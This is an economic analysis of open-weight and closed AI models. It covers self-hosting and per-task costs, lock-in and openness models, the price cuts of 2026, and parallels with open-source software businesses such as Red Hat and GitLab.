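Some firms have to self-host because their data may not leave their control. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that develops open models, says the businesses most interested in such models tend to be those in heavily regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, and those with enough traffic to care about the cost of each request. The price of hosted tokens is irrelevant to a hospital that cannot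 send patient records to a host. It has to compare running its own server with whatever else the rules allow, which may be a closed model in an approved cloud or no model at all.

Small models are the most promising ones for an ordinary business to run itself. At 25 requests a second, Patil's single H100 processed about 1.7 billion tokens a day for $168. An 8-billion-weight model could not handle the insurer's complicated claims, but it might sort incoming letters by type, especially after fine-tuning. Dheeraj Pandey, the chief executive of the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open models were almost as accurate as the leading closed ones on DevRev's own benchmark of business tasks. Hosts also charge little for small models, so the insurer would need enough letters to keep the processor busy before running its own model saved money.

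### Price per token and cost per task

A business that rents its model avoids these problems, but it can still misjudge the cost if it compares prices per token without considering how many tokens each model uses. The table shows list prices in July 2026 and the cost of running each model through Artificial Analysis's full set of tests, as reported by Taboga.

| Model | Type | Price per million tokens, in / out | Tokens per second | Cost of the tests |
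|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10 / $50 | 73 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5 / $25 | 58 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5 / $30 | 69 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $3 / $15 | 33 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 / $4.40 | 177 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2 / $6 | 52 | $640 |

Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens during the tests, while the median model produced 63 million. At $15 per million, K3's output cost about $1,950. The median number of tokens would have cost $945 at the same price. Artificial Analysis also publishes an average cost per task, which was $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, making K3 only 10% cheaper.

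K3 was also the slowest model in the table. It would take 15 seconds to write one of the insurer's 500-token drafts, not counting any reasoning beforehand, while Sol would take seven and GLM-5.2 three. GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper, but it scored 51 on the tests, compared with K3's 57.

Open models were not the cheapest at every level of quality. Artificial Analysis reported in the same month that three closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5, cost between $0.21 and $0.31 per task, compared with $0.32 for the open model GLM-5.2.

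The pattern also appears among very cheap models. *Switchcraft* (2026) tested models on choosing and calling software tools. The open model Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, despite its lower list price. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 12.4 at about $1.40 per attempt, while the closed GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.7 at the same cost with only 1/32 of the usual time limit. DeepSeek's model was the best choice only below about $0.33 per attempt.

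Sometimes a model that uses more tokens still costs much less to run because its price per token is so much lower. *RobotWorld* (2026) gave five models the same 84 robot-control tasks. Kimi K3 used about 2 billion tokens, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra, but its estimated cost was $624, compared with $9,913 for Astra. K3 also took three times as long. These totals include failed attempts, so they don't show the cost of each success.

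A model's average price per token also depends on the kind of work. With the earlier mix of four new input tokens to one output token, K3 averages $5.40 per million tokens. Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million for input that K3 has recently processed and stored, so work that reuses a lot of input has a lower average price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined coding tasks with K3 set to low reasoning effort, where about 90% of tokens were stored input and fewer than 4% were output. At those proportions, the average is about $1 per million tokens, and output still makes up half the bill.

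A firm can learn most of what it needs to know about running costs from a small trial. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on coding tasks and found that those that used many tokens on easy tasks also used many on hard ones. A model that uses twice as many tokens as its rival on a sample of the firm's tasks will therefore probably do so on the rest. The firm should run the trial in the harness it plans to use, because *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites research in which the cost of a finished software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model.

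### Falling prices and the decision to buy hardware

A firm that buys a server will recover its cost only if tokens stay expensive enough. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by 66% a quarter when a score was first reached and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

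In mid-July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index at $0.32 per task. A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash dated 31 July scored 50 at about $0.028, according to a chart Willison describes.

Other methods give a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices for more than 3,000 models and finds that the price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year, but the paper does not establish that the cost of a completed task fell, because newer models use more tokens to reason. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu measures prices across the market. A firm willing to keep changing models can expect a decline closer to Epoch AI's figure, less the cost of each move. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to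 what AI costs in practice.

Even the slower of these quality-adjusted declines in token prices could make a hardware purchase lose money. Suppose a $500,000 server replaces $200,000 worth of hosted tokens in its first year. If prices never changed, it would replace $800,000 worth over four years. If the price of equivalent tokens halves every year, the four-year total is $375,000, and the firm never recovers what it paid. At Epoch AI's rate, the total is $217,000.

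The owner can offset some of this by downloading better models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that improved algorithms make a given level of performance about three times cheaper each year on the same hardware. If the server's capacity tripled each year and the firm used all of it, the total at Epoch AI's rate would rise to about $259,000. But the firm would have to test each new model, and tianpan.co reports that new versions of the main open model families come out every two to four months.

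Renting a server by the hour avoids most of the risk of buying one, because the firm can stop when hosted tokens become cheaper. Cloud companies charge more for this flexibility. Patil notes that a firm can cut the hourly price by 30% to 70% if it reserves a machine in advance or lets the cloud company take it back at short notice. But a long reservation carries much the same risk as buying, because the firm is committed to the machine even if hosted tokens become cheaper.

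## How sellers of closed models keep their customers

A switching cost lets the seller of a closed model charge more later, but a buyer may foresee the higher price. Suppose an open model and a closed one are equally good. The open model costs 10 in each of two periods, and a business that starts with the closed model would have to spend 6 to leave it. In the second period the seller can charge 16, because the business would otherwise pay 6 to switch and 10 for the open model. A business that foresees this will pay only 4 in the first period, since it could use the open model for both periods for 20. The seller collects 20 in total, the same as if it had charged 10 in each period without lock-in.

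A short-sighted business looks only at today's prices. It pays 10 now and 16 later, so lock-in earns the seller an extra 6.

With a far-sighted buyer, lock-in also makes the seller's income riskier. If serving the business costs 5 per period, the seller loses 1 at first and earns 11 later. Its total profit is 10 with or without lock-in, but with lock-in the seller has to wait for the money, and it gets nothing if the business closes before then.

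### Lock-in against free software

*Lock-In Strategy in Software Competition* (Zhu and Zhou, 2012) found that lock-in can even leave a software company worse off when it competes with an open-source product. An earlier version, *Platform Battle with Lock-in* (Zhou and Zhu, 2006), explains the assumptions on which this result depends. The open-source product is free in both periods of the model, and everyone knows it will stay free. The software company cannot credibly promise a later price, because even if it fixed the licence fee, it could charge extra for upgrades or training. Customers differ in which product they prefer and in how much they can pay. An extra copy costs nothing to make.

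Prices here are scaled so that 1 is the most anyone would pay to have the company's product instead of the free one. Without switching costs, the company's best price is 0.5 in each period. It wins a quarter of the customers and earns 0.25 per customer in the market over the two periods. If it creates a switching cost of 0.2, its best prices become 0.3 and then 0.7. It still wins a quarter of the customers and earns 0.25, as in the example with 4 and 16.

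If the switching cost is high enough, the later price rises so far that some customers stop buying upgrades. Zhu and Zhou prove that the company then earns less than 0.25, its profit without lock-in. The early discount attracts customers who take it and then quit because they cannot afford the later price. In the 2006 version, where lock-in makes switching impossible, the company's profit is about 3 ÷ (2 × (6 + λ)) if all customers value the software highly. Here λ is the spread in what customers can pay. When λ = 1, the richest can pay twice as much as the poorest, and the profit is 0.214, or 14% less than without lock-in.

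The result reverses when customers are short-sighted, because they don't demand a discount for a price rise they don't expect. In an extreme case from the proofs, the company pays every customer 1 to join and then charges the price that earns it the most. If every customer values the software at 2.25 or more, the company does at least as well as it would without lock-in.

Lock-in lowers the combined benefit to customers and sellers, although some customers gain from the early discount. If both rivals are closed, however, Zhou and Zhu find that both should lock in their customers, provided that even the poorest customers can pay enough and the spread is wide enough. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with open models, so they may have a reason to lock in customers even if it does not help against open models.

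### Whether a hosted open model fits the theory

A business that rents an open model pays for every token, so the model is not free. That alone barely weakens the argument. If the open model in the first example costs 10 now and will cost 12 later, the closed seller can charge 18 later but only 4 now, for a total of 22, the same as without lock-in. The argument does require a supplier of the open model that cannot raise the price for its own locked-in customers, and competition between hosts roughly ensures this.

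A single developer's price is much less certain. In August 2026 DeepSeek announced a "significant" rise in the price of access to its models, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. A customer could take the published weights to another host, but would still pay more if DeepSeek's old price was below other hosts' costs. There may also be no other host. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only on Moonshot's terms for its first twelve days, and Mistral's licence for Large 4 restricts the sale of hosting.

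Open models also offer a weaker promise of free upgrades than open-source software does. Zhu and Zhou's second period covers upgrades, which the open-source project also gives away. But publishing a model's weights makes only that version permanently available. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but Xu and colleagues note that it offered no download when it introduced Muse Spark in April 2026. A business that had chosen Llama expecting free successors had to wait until October for Muse Spark Open.

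The assumption about the closed seller is more realistic. A contract can fix a price for a year or so, but developers replace their models within months and set a new price each time. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it promised the lower price for only three months.

It is harder to say whether business customers are far-sighted. A large company negotiating a contract over several years probably asks what happens when it ends, but a team choosing a model for one application may not. AI prices have also fallen for years, so even a careful buyer might not expect them to rise. Lock-in is therefore more likely to be profitable in AI than Zhu and Zhou's main result suggests, especially with small customers.

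### Low prices, learning and openness

Xu and colleagues reach a result more favourable to the seller, partly because they assume a short-sighted buyer. In their analysis, a business builds an application on a developer's model and decides how much to spend on adapting it based only on current profit. The developer plans over two periods, and in the second a rival arrives with an equally capable model at a low price.

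The developer chooses its fee, which can be high or low, and its openness. Openness here covers more than publishing weights. It includes documentation, tools, stable connections and licence terms, or anything else that makes the model cheaper to adapt. In the first period,

cost of adapting = c × Q₁² ÷ (1 + openness)

where Q₁ is the quality of the application and c sets the general level of costs. A better application attracts more use, and use teaches the business how to handle that family of models. In the second period, this experience divides the cost of staying by 1 + k × Q₁, where k is the strength of the learning. But the developer's published tools and documents also help with the rival's model, and they divide the cost of leaving by 1 + openness. Both developers are fully open in the second period and charge the low fee, so the business stays if

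k × Q₁ ≥ first-period openness

A developer that wants to keep a business as a customer can publish less, or charge less so that the business uses the model more and learns more. Xu and colleagues find that the best of three strategies depends on k.

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, be fully open and let the business leave in the second period.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but restrict openness enough to keep the business.
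- **Dominate:** charge the low fee and be fairly open, relying on experience to keep the business.

The table applies their formulas to the numbers from their main illustration, in which the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and full openness is 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | First-period quality | Developer's total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
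| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Defend is the worst outcome for the business in the first period, because the business pays the high fee for a model that is hard to adapt. Under Dominate, it gets a cheap model with good tools, and the developer earns back the discount in the second period. Closed developers that cut prices and hand out good tools in 2026 might be following this strategy. But Xu and colleagues warn against inferring the strategy from this behaviour, because a better model or more marketing could also keep customers loyal.

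### When compulsory openness backfires

If a law forces the developer in the last row to be fully open, its published resources help the rival so much that the developer can't keep the business as a customer in the second period. The developer then has no reason to invest in the relationship, so it raises its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The quality of the application in the first period drops from 5.4 to 3.1, even though the model is easier to adapt.

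The business benefits later, when it moves to a rival that is cheaper to adapt, and second-period quality rises from 13.6 to 14.1. The law reduces the combined gains of both developers, the business and its users by 13.0 in the first period and raises them by 8.4 in the second, so the total falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

With these numbers, the trap appears only if k is above about 0.257, and the analysis covers only values up to 0.267, so the range is narrow. Under Defend, compulsory openness always helps, because the fee is already high. Existing laws also require much less than full openness. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers to give technical documents to authorities and to firms that use their models, but to publish only a summary of the training content. The result is therefore a weak reason to oppose a disclosure rule, though it is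 a reason to watch how developers change their prices after one.

The trap can disappear if experience carries over to the rival's model. A business that has learned to write good test questions or spot invented facts can use those skills with any model. This lowers the cost of leaving as well as the cost of staying, so a low first fee does less to keep customers. If all experience carried over, it would give the developer no advantage over the rival. Dominate would then stop working, and a law could not push the developer out of it.

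To test how much skill carries over between models, Xu and colleagues suggest giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then measuring how much work each team needs to reach the same quality on new tasks with that model and with a rival's. The prompt tests described earlier cover a small part of this, and their mixed results suggest that how much carries over depends on the task.

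### Selling a service around the model

The formulas treat the two models as equally capable and leave out everything else a customer buys. Taboga argues that customers mostly want a working service and that publishing weights provides only one part of it. The table lists the five other parts Taboga names, what each would do for the insurer, and where the insurer could get it with an open model.

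| Part of the service | Use to the insurer | Source for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Builds the prompt and handles failures | An independent harness, or its own |
| Tools | Let the model look up a claim or run code | Its own systems, through a shared standard |
| Search | Finds the relevant policy wording or a new regulation | Its own document database, or a search company |
| Serving capacity | Produces drafts quickly on a busy morning | A host |
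| Guarantees | Cover uptime, security, data handling and support | A host or cloud company, for the service it runs |

The insurer could use an open model and get every part of the bundle elsewhere, but it would have to put the parts together and deal with several suppliers when something fails. It can search its own letters easily enough, but web search is harder to replace because it requires a large, current index of pages, which few companies have. Serving capacity can also run short, as Moonshot's did after it released Kimi K3.

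Closed developers also sell ranges of models. Anthropic has Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and OpenAI has Sol, Terra and Luna. An open model that matches Opus may still be too slow or expensive for work that a customer gives to Haiku. Models also differ in writing style, caution and whether they accept images or speech. An insurer that likes how a model writes to its policyholders may not care that another model has the same test scores.

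Developers also use records of customers' conversations, corrections and complaints to improve their next model. A rival can't buy these records, but it may be able to copy some of their value through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

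Taboga doubts that copying works well for long tasks. If a copied model has a small chance ε of departing from the original's path at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If a copied model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step (ε), its chance of making at least one is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. The original model learned during training how to recover from its own mistakes, but a copy trained on its answers doesn't fully acquire that skill. Closed developers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which is the most useful material for a copier. This might help to explain why open models trail further on private and longer tasks than on public tests, but Taboga considers it an open question how strong the protection is.

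Developers could go further and hold back their best models. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that they will release new models in their own products before offering them to outside software, partly to prevent distillation and partly to save computing power for more profitable uses.

### Agents and who chooses the model

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex combine the model and harness in one product, usually sold by subscription. Subscribers do not see a price per token, which makes it harder to compare the product with an open model. When OpenAI cut prices in July 2026, subscription prices stayed the same, but work done with the cheaper models used up less of the monthly allowance.

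A developer that sells its own agent both supplies the model and adapts it. Xu and colleagues analyse this as a merger between the model's supplier and the business that adapts it. The merged firm pays no fee for the model, so it invests more in adapting it, but it can no longer use a rival's model that may be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises the two firms' joint profit if learning is strong and can lower it if learning is weak.

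Google's Gemini agent chooses a model for each job by quality and cost. In October 2026 it could pick either Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. In *Edition 15*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) argues that whoever makes this choice for a business controls the relationship with the customer. A seller in that position could add an open model to the list and keep the customer, while the developer of the closed model it replaced would lose the work.

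Independent harnesses make it easier for customers to leave these products. Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that programmers who use OpenCode or Zed Agent can try another model by changing a setting, and concludes that model developers have little protection against substitutes. This conclusion is more convincing for a programmer who checks the results than for a company that has built permissions and automatic tests around one agent.

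### The price cuts of 2026

Prices rose in the first half of the year. By late May GPT-5.5 cost more than three times as much as GPT-5 had eight months earlier, according to ChatAI's *Rising API Costs Are Building a Price Ceiling* (2026), and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost three times as much per token as its predecessor. The new models were also better. Over the summer, prices began to fall. The table, based mainly on Woolf's timeline, shows prices in dollars per million tokens. "Stored input" is text that the model has recently processed.

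| Date | Model | Input / output | Stored input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.02 | was 1 / 6, stored 0.10 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 / 10 | 0.20 | temporary launch price made permanent |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 0.40 | was 5 / 30, stored 0.50 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 | 0.25 | Fable 5 was the same, stored 1 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 20 | 0.20 | Opus 5 was 5 / 25, stored 0.50 |
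| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 | 0.20 | half the August price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.01 | about half the July price of GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 / 10 | 0.10 | stored input halved within a week |

Users of agents gain the most when the price of stored input falls. Woolf estimates that Fable 5.1's price cut made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, based on stored input accounting for 96% to 99% of spending on coding agents. That share is probably too high. Even if 97% of the tokens were stored input, 2% new input and 1% output, stored input would make up only 58% of the cost at the old prices. The cut would then lower the average price from $1.67 to $0.94 per million tokens, or by 44%. Output is a small part of the text, but at the new prices it costs 200 times as much per token as stored input.

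Price cuts are an effective way to keep customers because they reduce the saving from leaving while the switching cost stays the same. The smaller firm in the earlier example uses 100 million tokens a day, with four input tokens for every output token. It would pay $1,000 a day for GPT-5.6 Sol at its June price and $200 for GLM-5.2, so it would recover a switching cost of $150,000 in about six months. GPT-6.1 Sol would cost it $360 a day. Moving from that model to GLM-5.2 would save only $160 a day, and the firm would need more than two and a half years to recover the switching cost. If upgrading took little work, the firm would get most of the saving by staying with OpenAI.

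OpenAI attributes its July price cuts to greater efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's models helped rewrite the software that runs them, which cut serving costs by 20%, and raised the efficiency of producing tokens by more than 15%. Together these gains would lower costs by roughly 30%, far less than the 80% cut in Luna's price, though OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements. OpenAI described the whole GPT-5.6 family as more efficient but did not change the price of Sol, the best of the three models, that day.

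Competition probably explains why customers received so much of the saving. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheaper Chinese open models as a source of pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes cheaper releases as an attempt to keep customers who were moving to Chinese rivals. A chart OpenAI published with the July cuts supports this view. It compares models on quality and cost per task, and Woolf notes that Luna at its old price would have lost to the open DeepSeek V4 Pro.

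OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other. They released GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 within hours of each other on 22 September. In *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the spending-management company Ramp, said the two were in a price war that reduced their ability to profit from AI. The price war had not yet visibly hurt Anthropic's sales. Its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $16.8 billion, and Patience reports an adjusted operating margin of 11%. In the previous quarter, revenue had grown by about 147%.

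Customers also responded to lower prices by buying more. On Vercel's gateway, the average cost of a token in October was 43% of its April level, but total spending had risen. The cuts did not keep every customer, and Yicai Global reports that OpenAI continued to lose software developers to cheaper Chinese competitors after July.

### Whether open models cap closed prices

Open models may hold down the price of closed ones even if few businesses use them. Patience makes this case in a few words: "they don't need to win market share to set the price." A threat to leave can be enough, and it is believable if the customer has somewhere to go. The most that a closed seller can charge is then

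open price + value of better quality and guarantees + switching cost per period

In the example at the start, this came to 10 + 0 + 6, or 16. If the open model's price fell from 10 to 5, the seller could charge no more than 11. Every customer of the closed model would save 5 without switching. Counting only the businesses that switch would miss this benefit.

The cap is higher where the closed model's better quality matters to the customer. In the earlier example, a draft cost the insurer 0.64 cents with GLM-5.2 and 2.75 cents with Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus produces one fewer bad draft in every hundred, saving an average of 2.5 cents of a clerk's time per letter, the insurer would pay up to 3.14 cents for it even with no switching cost. If the two models make equally few mistakes, the cap drops to 0.64 cents.

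Prices in 2026 fell most where open models offered the closest substitute, which is roughly what a cap of this kind would produce. On the same mix of input and output, OpenAI's cheapest model, Luna, cost $2 per million tokens in June, the same as GLM-5.2. By late September GPT-6 Luna cost $0.18, close to the $0.17 that DeepSeek had charged for V4 Flash in April. Sol, in the middle of OpenAI's range, became 64% cheaper. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had no equally good open rival when they came out, still cost $10 per million tokens for input and $50 for output.

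Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open models to generic medicines. Drug companies cut the price of an old treatment when a generic version appears, then concentrate on new treatments that don't have one yet. Alderson expects that if the leading developers suddenly raised prices fivefold, a huge number of customers would move to open models, especially for simpler work. Interconnects sees coding agents as the first large market where customers keep paying much more for the best closed model.

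The price rises before May don't fit this argument well, because good open models were already available. Either the cap was well above the old prices, or customers valued the new closed models enough to raise it. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could also have caused much of the later fall in prices, even without open models. Business users speaking at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said that both open models and cheaper releases from the two companies were helping them control costs.

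The cap that open models put on closed sellers' prices also depends on someone continuing to release new open models. A year-old open model limits the prices only of closed models that are no better than it. If hosts or developers such as DeepSeek charge more, closed sellers can too. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that medium-sized countries pay for a shared open model one or two steps behind the best. It would be meant to keep the market competitive, so it could succeed without becoming the most popular model.

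### Why open and closed software came to coexist

Sellers of closed software faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when free alternatives began to spread. Both kinds of software became profitable businesses, though many had feared that the profits from closed software would vanish. Taboga gives four reasons for this.

Open and closed software often served different customers. Open-source software suited organisations with engineers who wanted to inspect and change it, or with so many users that licence fees became expensive. Other customers wanted a finished product, with training and someone to call when it failed. AI customers divide in the same way, for example between a hospital that must run a model on its own machines and a small firm that wants an assistant that works on the first day.

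Closed sellers also added services that the free product lacked, such as managed databases, security and consulting. Taboga sees the services bundled with a closed AI model as the same strategy. These services protect the seller only as long as other companies can't offer the same ones with an open model at a lower price.

Free web-server software made it cheaper to build websites, and the whole market grew as the new sites needed databases and computing power that other companies sold. AI use has also grown fast enough for both open and closed models to expand, although a seller can still lose share in a growing market.

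Finally, sellers of closed software found ways to profit from open-source software. Microsoft once fought Linux, the free operating system, but later supported it on its Azure cloud. Amazon sold access to open-source programs that it did not own, and Oracle acquired the company that owned MySQL, a free rival to its own database. A company that controls something scarce, such as computing capacity or the customer relationship, can gain when the products around it become cheap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in that position in AI. A developer that earns most of its money from access to its own models has less other income to rely on if models become cheap.

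Taboga doesn't measure how much each of these explanations mattered, and they describe the industry as a whole. Companies whose main product became free could still lose heavily, so the survival of closed software in general is weak evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic will keep today's profits.

Open AI models also differ from open-source software in how new versions are supplied. Volunteers and many companies can improve an open-source program a little at a time, and an extra copy costs almost nothing to run on a computer the user already has. A competitive new AI model requires an expensive training run, and every answer uses more computing. Companies publish the leading open models for commercial reasons and could stop. They will probably continue only if giving the weights away helps them earn money in another way.

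## Earning money from support contracts and paid editions

Companies can earn money from free software by charging to support it. Red Hat, best known for its version of Linux, was earning about $1 billion a year from subscriptions by 2012. Several developers of open AI models now also sell support and paid extras, though a model is harder to support than a program.

### What a business buys when the software is free

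Riehle's *The Single-Vendor Commercial Open Source Business Model* describes four things that customers of open-source companies pay for. Some buy a different licence, often because they need legal protection or can't accept the free licence's terms. Others pay for features that the free version lacks, or for "operational comfort", such as bug fixes, a help line and monitoring. Customers also pay for consulting, training and installation.

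Suppose the insurer keeps its claims database on a Linux server. It could download Linux for free, but its staff would have to pick a version, test it with the database and watch for security flaws. With a Red Hat subscription, the insurer gets a tested version, fixes for up to ten years and someone to call for help. The makers of the server and the database have also certified that version, meaning they have agreed to support their products on it. Without that certification, the database company might refuse to help when something breaks.

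Red Hat did not have to write all of Linux itself. *Generating Value Through Open Source* (August, Shin and Tunca, 2018) quotes an interview in which James Whitehurst, then Red Hat's chief executive, explained that new features came from the open-source community while Red Hat did the patching and maintenance.

Patching is a good business because one fix serves every subscriber. If 100 engineers cost $20 million a year, maintaining the software costs $20,000 per customer with 1,000 customers and $2,000 with 10,000. Consulting doesn't get cheaper per customer, because three engineers who spend a year at one customer's office cost $600,000 and the next customer needs three more.

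### Red Hat's growth and why few companies repeated it

Red Hat's revenue was about $91 million in the year to February 2003, when it was moving customers from boxed copies of Linux to yearly subscriptions. Revenue passed $1 billion in the year to February 2012 and reached $2.9 billion in the year to February 2018. Subscriptions made up 88% of the $2.9 billion, and training and consulting made up the rest. IBM bought the company in July 2019 for about $34 billion, roughly ten times its yearly revenue.

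Most users of free software never pay anyone for help. Riehle cites a 2008 report from the research firm IDC in which less than 1% of open-source installations had paid services from an outside company. At that rate, a program with 100,000 installations would have fewer than 1,000 paying customers. If each paid $5,000 a year, they would bring in less than $5 million, enough to pay about 25 engineers but no sales staff. Linux had so many users that a small paying share was enough to support a business, and other companies shared the cost of developing it.

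A rival can also sell support for the same code. In 2006 Oracle began offering support for Red Hat's version of Linux at about half Red Hat's price. Red Hat kept growing, helped by its certifications and its reputation for knowing the code, but a smaller company might not have kept growing against the same competition.

Hortonworks used nearly the same approach as Red Hat. It sold support for Hadoop, a free program for processing large amounts of data, and gave away all its software. In 2017 it lost about $200 million on revenue of about $260 million, and in January 2019 it merged with Cloudera, its main competitor, which sold closed-source add-ons as well as support.

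### Open core and dual licensing

Under the open-core model, the basic software is free and a company sells extra features. GitLab, for example, makes software that programmers use to store and test code. A small team can do most of its work with the free edition, while a bank might pay for security scans and rules about who must approve a change. GitLab sells the paid editions as a hosted service and as software that customers run on their own machines. Its revenue was $759 million in the year to January 2025.

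In dual licensing, a company offers the same software under a free licence and a paid one. The database MySQL was free under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. A company that wanted to ship MySQL inside a closed product could buy a commercial licence instead. Sun Microsystems bought MySQL's developer in 2008 for about $1 billion.

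To sell a second licence, a company has to own the code or have permission to relicense it. According to Riehle, companies that do this therefore refuse outside contributions or ask contributors to hand over their copyright. Red Hat could not have sold a separate licence for Linux, because thousands of people and companies own parts of it.

Riehle thinks the biggest danger is that the paid product will compete with the free one. If GitLab's free edition is too good, fewer customers upgrade, but if it is too limited, programmers may never start using it.

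AI developers can use both methods, since they usually own the whole model. In 2025 Mistral kept its Medium 3 model closed while publishing the weights of smaller ones, much like open core. The Canadian company Cohere published the weights of its Command A model that year under a licence that barred commercial use, so a business needed a separate agreement with Cohere to run it. Either method works only while no other developer offers an equally good model on freer terms.

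### When it pays to open the software

August and colleagues studied this choice with a mathematical model, first in *Licensing and Competition for Services in Open Source Software* (2013) and then in the 2018 paper, which adds licences. It has two main companies: the originator, which created the software, and the contributor, which can help develop it and also sell services for it. They make their decisions in this order:

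1. The originator decides whether to keep the software closed or open it.
2. The originator decides how much effort to put into development.
3. The contributor sees this and chooses its own effort.
4. Both companies set prices for their services. If the software is closed, the originator also sets a licence fee.
5. Each customer buys from the originator, the contributor or a basic support firm, or does without the software.

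Basic support firms have put no effort into the software, so they offer lower quality and compete until their price only covers their costs. Each extra unit of development effort costs more than the last. In the open case,

originator's quality = quality of the shared software + a × its own effort + b × contributor's effort

Here a measures how much the originator's own development work improves its services, and b measures how much the contributor's work improves them. The contributor's quality has the same form. Effort from either company can also improve the shared software, which benefits everyone. If the software is closed, the contributor can't improve it and b is zero.

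An originator that keeps its software closed sets two prices, one for the licence and one for the service. If its services are at least as good as the contributor's, it sells them at cost and profits from the licence fee, which leaves the contributor without customers. For example, if the software and service together are worth 100 to the most demanding customer and the service costs 10 to provide, the originator charges 45 for the licence and 10 for the service. If the contributor's services are better, the originator may sell its own below cost and recover the loss through the licence fee.

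Opening the software removes the licence fee, so both companies have to earn their money from services. The 2013 paper finds that the originator should still open the software if the contributor is an efficient developer. The contributor then offers the best service to the most demanding customers, while the originator serves the rest with software the contributor has helped improve. If the contributor is inefficient, the originator should keep the software closed and force the contributor out of the market.

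This advice can reverse when a contributor is very strong. According to the 2018 paper's summary of the earlier results, once the code is open, such a contributor can use its efficiency and prices to drive the originator out of the services market. An originator that expects this may keep the software closed, which lowers the software's quality. A more capable contributor can therefore reduce the combined benefit to companies and customers.

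The 2018 paper gives Geronimo, a free program for running business applications, as an example of a project with a strong contributor. IBM put far more resources into it than Covalent, a smaller company that employed some of the project's founders. JBoss, a rival program, had a strong originator that kept control of development and led the market for support. Red Hat later bought that company.

### How the licence changes the result

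The licence affects b, the originator's benefit from the contributor's work. Restrictive licences such as the GPL make b high because the contributor has to share its improvements. Permissive licences such as MIT or Apache make b low because the contributor can keep its improvements private.

A high b can hurt the originator by making the two companies' services too similar. The table applies the 2018 price formulas to three levels of quality for the originator, assuming that the contributor's support is worth $100,000 a year more than basic support to the most demanding customer and that serving a customer costs little. Profits are averages over all potential customers, before development costs.

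| Originator's advantage over basic support | Originator's margin per contract | Originator's share of customers | Originator's profit | Contributor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4,200 | 26% | $1,100 | $22,200 |
| $50,000 | $7,100 | 29% | $2,000 | $16,300 |
| $90,000 | $2,900 | 32% | $900 | $4,200 |

In the last row, the originator's support is nearly as good as the contributor's, and the two cut prices until neither earns much. The contributor would also have less reason to improve the software. A more permissive licence can therefore raise the originator's profit by keeping the two services different. August and colleagues prove this for a contributor that can develop software very cheaply, provided that b is between 4/9 and 1 times the contributor's benefit from its work. Customers can still lose, because weaker competition raises prices and the contributor's work may not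 improve the shared software much.

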